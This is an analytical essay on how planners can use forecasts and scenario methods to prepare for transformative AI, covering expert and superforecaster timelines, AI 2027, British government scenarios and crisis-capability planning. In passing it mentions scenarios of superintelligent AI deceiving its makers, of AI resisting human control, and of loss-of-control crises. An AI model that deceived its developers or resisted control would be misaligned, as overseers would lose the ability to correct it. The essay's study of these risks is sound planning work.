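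The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters, meaning people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. After months of debate and millions of words, the experts still put the risk of human extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did, and neither group had moved far. Convergence Analysis, the research group behind the comparison of AI governance strategies, quotes the organisers as calling this disagreement their most puzzling scientific question.

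Some of the tournament's shorter questions have since been settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the chances that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
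| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance got a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Both groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

This doesn't show that planners should generally prefer experts. Climate technology experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts may expect more from the technology they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate when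 progress is fast.

Two other results matter more for planners. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and probably a little more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend. A ministry with one trusted adviser should therefore at least compare the adviser's forecast with a trend line and a group median.

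People have underestimated AI in the past, but a planner can't tell from that how much to correct today's forecasts. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the programming test that O'Reilly used, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Moving every forecast towards faster progress would have made the first less accurate and the second more accurate.

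### Current forecasts of advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as the person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

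Planners can easily misread these dates, because they apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s, by a rough calculation. The same adjustment lowers the experts' 25% chance of AGI by 2039 to about 20%.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030. By November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, though only with a 50% success rate.

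*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The panel's Brier score for this question is a respectable 0.16. But a 60% chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, and the proof came within about a year of the report. A planner who relied on the panel would have thought such a result likely by 2040 but been surprised that it came so early.

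The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, expects much faster progress. Its members update their forecasts several times a year, so others can follow how they change:

- In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.
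- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had barely changed.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

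The November change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

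The forecasters deserve credit for reporting this and looking for the fault in their model. But the new forecast relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range, since METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Some of the supporting calculations also use Anthropic staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic.

Different definitions can't explain most of the gap between this group and the panel. The AI Futures Project's top milestone requires AI to beat the best experts, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. The panel adds a limit on cost, but that would hardly delay AGI by decades. However, the panel answered six months before METR's November report, and its members might give earlier dates now.

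This gap affects which plan is best. In the previous section's invented table of AI strategies, strategic advantage became a better choice than cooperation once the chance of a short timeline passed about 59%. The panel's answers imply a chance far below 59%, while the AI Futures Project's probably imply one above it. A government that asked both groups would get precise probabilities but still not know which strategy to choose.

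### Next quarter and the next 20 years

Forecasters have shown skill mainly on questions whose answers could be checked within months. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Typical questions in its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for an IPO by mid-March.

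The AI systems have almost caught up with human forecasters. They trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, though the four best individual forecasters were still people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion from a separate test.

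For planners, cost matters as much as accuracy. A labour ministry could never have hired ten superforecasters to revise 200 forecasts every week, but it can probably afford to have AI do it. AI forecasts could cover almost every signpost in a scenario set.

None of this shows that anyone can forecast when transformative AI will arrive or what it will do. Convergence Analysis points out that forecasters have no clear set of similar events to base their estimates on. There are also few long-range forecasts to score. In Prieto's data, forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about forecasts made 20 years ahead.

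Long-range forecasts also change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, describes a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and when they would have fully automated human labour. The median dates were 2047 and 2116. Some delay between the two makes sense, because employers might keep people whom machines could replace, but 69 years is a long time. In a survey one year earlier, the median dates were 13 and 48 years later than these. Even for a single definition, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

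In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the risks by 2100, so short-range accuracy gives planners little basis for choosing between long-range forecasts. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI test results therefore don't show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong, although they are a reason to ask whether both came from assuming slow progress. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

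Forecasts are therefore a better guide than a matrix for decisions that depend on the next year or so, such as whether a hospital should renew a one-year AI contract. For decisions that depend on the 2030s, forecasts mostly show how much informed people disagree. A planner who follows one group's central date is taking a side, while a matrix at least keeps other dates in view. This may partly explain why people in the fishery experiment chose robust strategies more often with scenarios than with forecasts.

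### One path with dates on it

Some writers combine the two approaches in a single detailed story with dates. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, describes each year in turn. Admirers credit it with foreseeing several important developments, including models that reason step by step and the spread of chatbots. Listing only the correct predictions can make a story seem more accurate than it was, so a planned comparison of its predictions with what happened is more informative.

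*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known work, follows a fictional AI company from 2025 to superintelligence. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Its stated aim is "predictive accuracy", which most scenario planners would reject as a goal. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first year of the story with what happened.

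| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
| Investors value a leading company at $500 billion by June 2025 | They did so in October |
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | This was about right |

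For each quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of change with the story's pace. The $500 billion valuation, for instance, took about six months from publication instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. They estimated overall progress at about 65% of the story's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. Most of the predictions without numbers were on time.

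No scenario matrix gets a check like this, but the grade depends partly on judgement. Averaging over individual predictions instead of over categories gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The length of coding tasks was either exactly on pace or a third behind, depending on which curve counted as the prediction. The graders had to choose because the published graph contained an error. They were also grading their own work, though they published the figures so that others could check them.

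At a steady pace, the story's leap to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if spending on computing slowed. By November the same group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the story. Someone who read the February grade and put off planning by a year or two would now have to reconsider. The grade was accurate for 2025, but no one could tell from it whether the pace would hold.

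It also tested the part of the story that matters least to most planners. The two endings depend on whether a superintelligent AI would deceive its makers in 2027, and revenue and test scores in 2025 are weak evidence about that.

The other danger is that people remember one vivid path and forget the rest. Seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI, not the date by which it gave AGI even odds. These dates can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other half over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2029, so a reader who remembers only the title will plan for the wrong date.

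In the freight studies, a single scenario seemed to sway experts in a similar way. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem aware of this risk, since they called their story one of many possible futures and offered prizes for the best alternatives. A planner could include *AI 2027* in a stress test as a demanding scenario with unusually clear signposts, alongside others in which AI progress stalls or governments intervene much earlier.

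### Forecasts inside a set of scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. They say planners should stop arguing over exact probabilities and prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Their review is mostly a synthesis and doesn't test this advice. Language models drafted it, and researchers directed and checked the work.

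Planners can use forecasts to set the ends of an axis. A ministry planning around the date of AGI might use the middle half of the expert panel's answers, which runs from 2039 to 2065. That range leaves out the AI Futures Project's view, so the early end should be 2027 or 2028. The late end needs similar care, because a ministry that drew its scenarios only from forecasts of when AGI arrives could easily forget that AI progress might stall for a long time. Sarma and colleagues consider a long stall plausible, though they largely assume continued progress and don't work out the stall. The median expert on the panel gives a 20% chance that, by 2100, most of the panel will still not have agreed that AGI exists.

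In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a closer combination of scenarios and forecasting in *Foreign Affairs*. Planners first write their scenarios, then break each one into a cluster of questions for forecasters that can be settled within a year or two. The forecasts indicate which scenario the world seems to be heading for, and they can change months before a signpost appears.

Here is how it might work with two of the World Economic Forum's four scenarios for jobs, using invented probabilities.

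| Question, to be settled by the end of 2027 | Chance if the Co-Pilot Economy is coming | Chance if the Age of Displacement is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Will unemployment among recent graduates pass 10%? | 20% | 80% |
| Will most large companies in a named survey have AI agents running a whole department? | 30% | 60% |

Suppose forecasters put the first question at 50%. If the Age of Displacement has probability p, then 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.5, so p is 50%. If they put the second question at 36%, then 0.3 + 0.3p = 0.36, and p is only 20%. The two answers conflict, a problem that four written stories would not have revealed. Perhaps the ministry guessed the numbers in the table badly, or perhaps graduates are losing jobs for a reason neither scenario includes, such as an ordinary recession.

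The method works only if the questions distinguish between the scenarios, and good ones are hard to find. To look for some, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers were expected to change their estimates most. An earlier paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposes tournaments that hold people accountable for their answers to short-term questions while they also consider long-term ones.

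Attaching a probability to a whole scenario is riskier than forecasting its parts. In its first panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists to forecast how the panel would later judge which had happened. An answer of 25% for rapid progress could mean that a quarter of the panel would choose it, or that there was a one-in-four chance that everybody would. The Institute's report misreported the answers, and the Institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP* after a critic, titotal, explained the mistake. Respondents also had no way to say that none of the three scenarios would fit.

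Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. An official who knows only that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small trial in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results. Such forecasts help planners decide in advance how to respond to a signpost.

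Conditional forecasts could in principle show how rivals would respond to a plan, which the matrix cannot do. But they are easy to misread. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI race with a rival country is already brewing. The government launches a crash programme 80% of the time if a race is brewing and 20% of the time if it isn't. A race follows 90% of the time if one is brewing and 10% of the time if it isn't, whatever the government does. Accurate forecasters would then put the chance of a race at 68% if the government launches the programme and 21% if it doesn't, although the programme has no effect. Officials who blamed the programme for the difference would be making the same mistake as someone who credits scenario planning with the profits of companies that could already afford it.

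Only one forecast in such a pair can ever be scored, because the government either launches the programme or doesn't. Forecasters could build a record on smaller decisions that many organisations face. For example, they could forecast how adopting AI diagnosis would change a hospital's waiting times, and the hospitals could choose at random which of them adopt it first.

Finally, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners set triggers, results that would make them reconsider their assumptions. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If the 27-hour task length that METR reported in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 80 hours, or two work weeks, in about five and a half months, though only with a 50% success rate. A department that adopts this trigger now could need its revised plan by summer 2027.

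## Are there better ways of choosing scenarios than two axes?

Forecasts can add dates and probabilities to a set of scenarios, but somebody still has to choose the set, and crossing two axes is the quickest way to do it. Some planners work with five, 14 or more uncertainties. Others begin with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. These methods take far longer than the afternoon needed to draw a two-axis matrix, so they are worth using only if they fix a flaw in the matrix that could change the decision.

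### Five axes, 32 combinations and a vote

The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with morphological analysis, the method that the Centre for Future Generations also used. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes four stages:

1. Staff and experts listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
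2. They gave each of the five an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.
3. Two outcomes on five axes make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent or especially implausible, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

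The third stage depends on fewer judgements than it seems to. If the team decides that two outcomes on different axes cannot occur together, that judgement removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations. Four such judgements can cut the 32 to 13, for example if the axes are arranged in a row and no two neighbours can both be at their high end. Planners should therefore record each judgement so that others can dispute it.

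*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human civilisation might look to distant astronomers, chose its scenarios by scoring the consistency of every pair of outcomes from 0 to 3 and keeping only the pairs that scored 2 or 3. This left three scenarios. The AI model Claude supplied arguments for the scores, and people made the final decisions.

GO-Science's method includes more than the two critical uncertainties that a matrix allows. It took several workshops and the time of more than 70 experts. GO-Science also warned that it had worked quickly, to be ready for an AI safety summit in November 2023, and might have missed evidence. Voting for interesting scenarios may also favour dramatic ones.

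The first set deliberately contained no largely favourable scenario. The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that departments can test their own policies against them, and most of the experts thought AI would go well only if governments acted. But a department that tests a safeguard only in troubled scenarios will find it hard to tell whether it is excessive.

### What the 2026 edition changed

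For the second edition, the office kept the framework and rewrote the stories. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption, because how many people use AI is a different question from what AI does to their jobs. It also moved constraints such as shortages of computing power into the capability axis. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on six axes:

| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
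|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seems plausible in 2030. AI that scores 1 on capability is still much more capable than today's.

Two axes would hide differences between the scenarios in the table. On a chart of capability against security, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would be at almost the same point. But the first is an economic boom with stable unemployment, while in the second unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad.

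The office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. This scenario replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes moved into Take-Off. The office also lowered the safety score of Take-Off's predecessor from 4 to 1, since the story is about AI that resists human control. It raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because AI cannot displace workers on that scale unless many employers use it. The scores are rough, however. Slow Burn's access score is 3 in its own narrative but 2 in the list of changes.

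Six axes with two ends each would give 64 combinations, but the office does not seem to have repeated the count. Four of the five scenarios in the 2026 set were developed from the old ones, so the set still depends on the 2023 vote.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges the limits of the new set. The most important for planners is that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption. In the table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office accepts that adoption could be low despite high capability if few people can get access or if legal and cultural barriers persist, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

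This is the world of pent-up job losses that was also missing from O'Reilly's merged axis. The 2023 set came closer, because its Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. So planners who use six axes can still make an assumption about how two of them move together.

The office lists other limits:

- No axis covers social effects such as loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs.
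- Shortages of computing power, data or energy might hold back the use of AI in many futures.
- Public trust may turn out to be one of the main influences on adoption, especially if it leads governments to intervene, but the scenarios exclude government intervention.
- Part of the evidence on capability comes from METR's measurements of software tasks, which do not directly measure messier kinds of work.

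The office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, so a department whose plan does well in three scenarios and badly in two still needs a decision rule or its own probabilities. The office suggests that departments use a separate exercise to consider wildcards, which are shocks such as the big technology companies falling behind and failing to catch up.

Shell's record suggests that departments need scenarios written around their own decisions, and the Department of Health and Social Care has tried this. Its staff treated advanced AI as given because their main question was how the health system would use it. They took the three scenarios in which AI is most capable, extended them further into the future, and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The scenarios became more relevant, but the department had dropped the two in which progress slows,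 so a programme that succeeds only if AI keeps improving could do well in all three that remained.

### Fifteen million futures

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through the combinations by hand for at most about four to six uncertainties. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, had enough variables for 486 combinations. They tested the law against one variable at a time, which is manageable but misses any problem that arises only when two outcomes occur together.

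Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went much further. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of the transition, the region that leads and the strength of international governance. Each has three or four possible conditions, and multiplying them gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (They list 47 conditions, but this multiplication accounts for only 46. A fifth dimension with four conditions would raise the total to about 20 million.)

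Checking pairs makes this number manageable. There are only about 1,000 pairs of conditions from different dimensions, and one inconsistent pair removes more than 900,000 combinations. GO-Science's five axes, by contrast, gave 40 pairs and only 32 combinations, so the staff could almost as easily have read all the combinations.

Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition, averaged the ratings for each pair, and grouped the results. This produced four scenarios, as many as a two-axis matrix, but each covers all 14 dimensions. In one, many AI systems interact. The experts were more confident about this than about a single powerful agent.

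Convergence Analysis objects that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert opinion, so they are only as good as the experts' forecasts. That is a serious weakness, given how far experts have underestimated AI. The averages also don't show whether two outcomes could happen together. If experts give a fast transition and strict international control equally high ratings, the average is high, but someone still has to judge whether the two are compatible.

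The method corrects the narrowness of two axes more thoroughly than any other, but it requires an expert survey and a computer model that few officials could check. Its results may also be hard to reproduce. The Centre for Future Generations cautions that its own mix of morphological analysis and expert discussion may not be practical for other studies.

### Scoring how uncertainties affect each other

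A pair check can only keep or remove a pair, but most influences vary in strength. The 2026 edition of the British scenarios describes many of them in words. For instance, more secure systems may get more autonomy and so displace more workers, while more capable systems may start an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating. Cross-impact balance replaces such descriptions with scores that can be added up, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly supports).

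Here is an invented example with three uncertainties. Each cell shows how strongly the condition on the left pushes towards the outcome at the top. A minus sign means the condition pushes towards the opposite outcome.

| If this is the case | High capability | Wide adoption | High public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability | – | +2 | −1 |
| Modest capability | – | −2 | +1 |
| Wide adoption | +1 | – | −1 |
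| Narrow adoption | −1 | – | +1 |
| High trust | 0 | +1 | – |
| Low trust | 0 | −1 | – |

A scenario is consistent if every outcome in it is the one that the others push towards. For example, a scenario with high capability, wide adoption and high trust is inconsistent, because capability and adoption each push trust down by 1, and the total of −2 means trust should be low. Checking outcomes in pairs would probably miss this, because high trust is compatible with either of the other two on its own.

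If trust is low instead, adoption gets +2 from capability and −1 from distrust, for a total of +1, so it stays wide. Capability gets +1 from adoption and stays high, and trust stays low, so this scenario is consistent. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is modest capability, narrow adoption and high trust.

The result can depend on very few scores. Suppose the group decides that distrust hinders adoption by −3, and that investors will fund AI developers whatever their sales, which changes both scores for adoption's effect on capability to zero. Wide adoption combined with low trust is no longer consistent. In its place comes high capability with narrow adoption and low trust, the kind of world that the British scenarios leave out. (Trust is now under equal pressure in both directions, and the method accepts ties.)

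In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied cross-impact balance to a famous two-axis set, the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel published in 2000. The set had four main storylines. One axis ran from economic to environmental priorities, and the other from a globalising world to a more regional one. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the storylines differed widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

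This is the best evidence that two faults of the matrix occur in practice. The quadrants were not equally coherent, and the axes drew attention away from a future that mattered, since China's coal use more than doubled in the decade after the scenarios came out. But Schweizer and Kriegler wrote after that boom, and hindsight may have influenced the scores, which are judgements.

The method takes a lot of expert time. With 15 uncertainties and three outcomes each, experts must agree on 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, or nearly 160 hours of discussion at five minutes per score. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) tested a faster approach on a problem of this size, Germany's energy transition to 2050. One AI model played five experts in different fields, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, and rated its confidence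 in each score.

The computer then simulated many paths from 2025 to 2050, adding shocks and varying the scores at random, by more where confidence was low. It counted how often a scenario stayed consistent. This is a good remedy for the sensitivity in the small example, because a scenario that is consistent under only one exact set of scores would rarely appear. Anyone can look up the reason for a score in the transcripts, but they are more than 250,000 words long and few people will read them all.

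When one model plays all five experts in a debate, their opinions come from a single source and may share its blind spots. Ross and Ross suggest using several different models instead. They also acknowledge two limits that matter for transformative AI. First, a consistent set of scores does not guarantee a coherent story. Second, the method looks for states in which the influences settle down, so it does not model a sudden break after which the old influences no longer apply.

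### Starting from the plan's failures

All the methods so far produce scenarios before anyone looks at a plan. In scenario discovery the plan comes first, so an uncertainty becomes part of a scenario only if it affects whether the plan works. Suppose a labour ministry wants to test a retraining programme:

1. The ministry sets a goal, for example that nobody who loses a job to AI waits more than a year for a training place.
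2. It lists the uncertain inputs and a range for each, such as how fast employers adopt AI and how many people find new work unaided.
3. A computer simulates the programme in, say, 1,000 combinations of these inputs.
4. Analysts mark the runs that miss the goal. Suppose there are 200.
5. An algorithm looks for a simple description of the failures, such as "adoption takes under four years and fewer than a third of people find work unaided". This description is the scenario.
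6. The ministry changes the programme and runs the simulation again.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Bryant and Lempert (2010) judge such a description by its coverage, its density and how easy it is to interpret. Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes. Density is the share of the runs it includes that are failures. If the description above fits 180 runs, including 150 of the 200 failures, its coverage is 75% (150 ÷ 200) and its density is 83% (150 ÷ 180). A looser description that fits 400 runs, including 190 failures, has 95% coverage but only 48% density, so more than half of the futures it warns about would not be failures. Descriptions that use few inputs are usually easier to interpret. Bryant and Lempert demonstrated the method on a proposed American requirement for renewable energy.

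Scenario discovery is usually one step in robust decision making, a procedure Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts compare several plans across all the simulated futures and pick one that does acceptably in most of them. They then find the conditions in which it fails and look for changes or alternatives that would do better there. They ask only at the end how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to become the better choice. That threshold is the same idea as a switch point. Planners who distrust probabilities can therefore do much of the analysis before they need any. Groves and Lempert (2007) used this approach for long-term water planning in California, in *A new analytic method for finding policy-relevant scenarios*.

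The approach fixes the weakest step of the matrix, in which a group guesses which uncertainties matter most. The ministry might find that its programme depends heavily on the share of people who find work without help and hardly at all on the speed of AI progress. But the method needs a simulation and people who can run it, and it can only find failures caused by something in the model. It would miss an export order that shut down the ministry's software unless somebody had thought to include one.

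Parker and colleagues tested how people respond to such scenarios in two experiments and a set of interviews. Failures often lie along a diagonal, where neither of two inputs is extreme but their combination is. Analysts can describe these cases more simply and accurately by merging the two inputs into one. Participants preferred the merged version, but mainly when the inputs were similar in kind, such as two fuel prices that merge easily into a general cost of energy. O'Reilly's merger of capability and adoption combines less similar inputs, so readers may find it harder to use even where it fits the data.

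The experts whom Parker and colleagues interviewed found traditional scenarios easier to understand and better for deciding what a study should cover. They thought computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. The study did not measure whether either kind helped anyone choose a better plan, but these opinions suggest that a ministry could use a matrix at the start of a project and scenario discovery when it has programmes to compare.

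### What could simulate transformative AI?

California's water planners had long records of rainfall and demand to build on. Several models of transformative AI exist, but none has a comparable record to build on.

Sarma and colleagues point to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which simulates how AI that speeds up AI research leads to still better AI. It could generate hundreds of paths for AI capability, some slow and some abrupt, but a labour ministry would need another model to estimate job losses from those paths. The economic model of Korinek and colleagues could provide that estimate.

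Another option is the causal map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, which links 26 factors, each with its own smaller model, to the probability of an existential catastrophe. Planners can represent a policy as a change to one of the factors, which scenario discovery requires. But Convergence Analysis considers the approach fragile because the map has to be right from the start, and a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

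Such models can fail quickly. If a planner had drawn 1,000 futures from the AI Futures Project's model in August 2026, fewer than 40 would have included the speed-up in AI research that the group reported in November. Scenario discovery suffers less from this problem than forecasting does, because analysts usually sample the whole range of each input evenly instead of favoring the values they think most likely. But its results still depend on the model's structure and on the ranges people chose.

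Planners can avoid much of the problem by simulating the plan instead of AI. Suppose the ministry has 100,000 training places a year. If half of displaced workers need a place, the programme fails once more than 200,000 people a year are displaced. If a quarter need one, it fails above 400,000. The ministry can work this out without a theory of AI progress, and then ask which AI futures would displace that many people. Slow Burn might not, and Transformation Economy probably would. This simple model leaves out a lot, such as whether the training leads to jobs that still exist, but the ministry's staff can understand it and question its assumptions.

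### Starting from what a government must be able to do

Governments could also ask which abilities they would need in a crisis, whatever caused it. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies it to AI, partly in response to Britain's experience with COVID-19. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms.

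Mengesha and colleagues consider four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For every type they chose three axes, each with two ends, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives eight combinations per type, and their library contains 28 scenarios. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the most severe.

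Next they listed 65 abilities, each an action on a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each ability in each scenario, they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it meets a need that arises in the scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated how effective it is and how much harm it does to others.

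A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers. It might favour abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, only decisive abilities that could change the course of a crisis, or only those without a substitute in the worst cases. Getting institutions to act together and taking joint international action ranked highest under most rules. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive abilities, under which containing a deployed model ranked first.

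If this holds up, governments could start on coordination before they agree on how likely each crisis is. But Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they say they consider the ranking tentative. All the rules also require an ability to be effective, so some agreement between them was to be expected.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all 12 right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A matrix of possible worlds does not show this. The Australian government had a simpler version of the same weakness in the Medicare breach, because it could not respond to an incident it had not heard about.

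Mengesha and colleagues also compared their library with the five British scenarios and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them. They conclude that a government cannot dismiss the crises as outside the futures it has already accepted. This is fair, but fitting two of five broad scenarios is an easy test, and the team did the matching itself. Most of the crises also fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so a minister who expects slow progress could still give them low priority.

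The approach fixes two faults of the matrix. It goes beyond describing possible worlds to identify things a government can buy, train or legislate for, and it lets each type of crisis have its own axes. Its main drawback is the expert time it takes, since rating 65 abilities in 28 scenarios with several raters would require thousands of judgements. The ratings also give every scenario equal weight, so whoever chooses the scenarios influences the result. For example, the US once derived its list of emergency abilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. The method also identifies what a government needs but not when to pay for it, so signposts are still necessary.

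### Games and generated histories

Tabletop exercises can show how a rival might respond to a plan, which none of these methods does. People play the governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems, and a facilitator tells them the results of their moves. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Players often reached international agreements that proved hard to sustain, and cybersecurity was repeatedly crucial.

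The facilitators who reported these patterns also helped decide what the moves led to, so the patterns may partly reflect their own views. One session takes a dozen busy people perhaps a day and produces one possible course of events. A government that wants to know whether its crash programme would start a race should therefore play the game several times, with and without the programme, and with different people.

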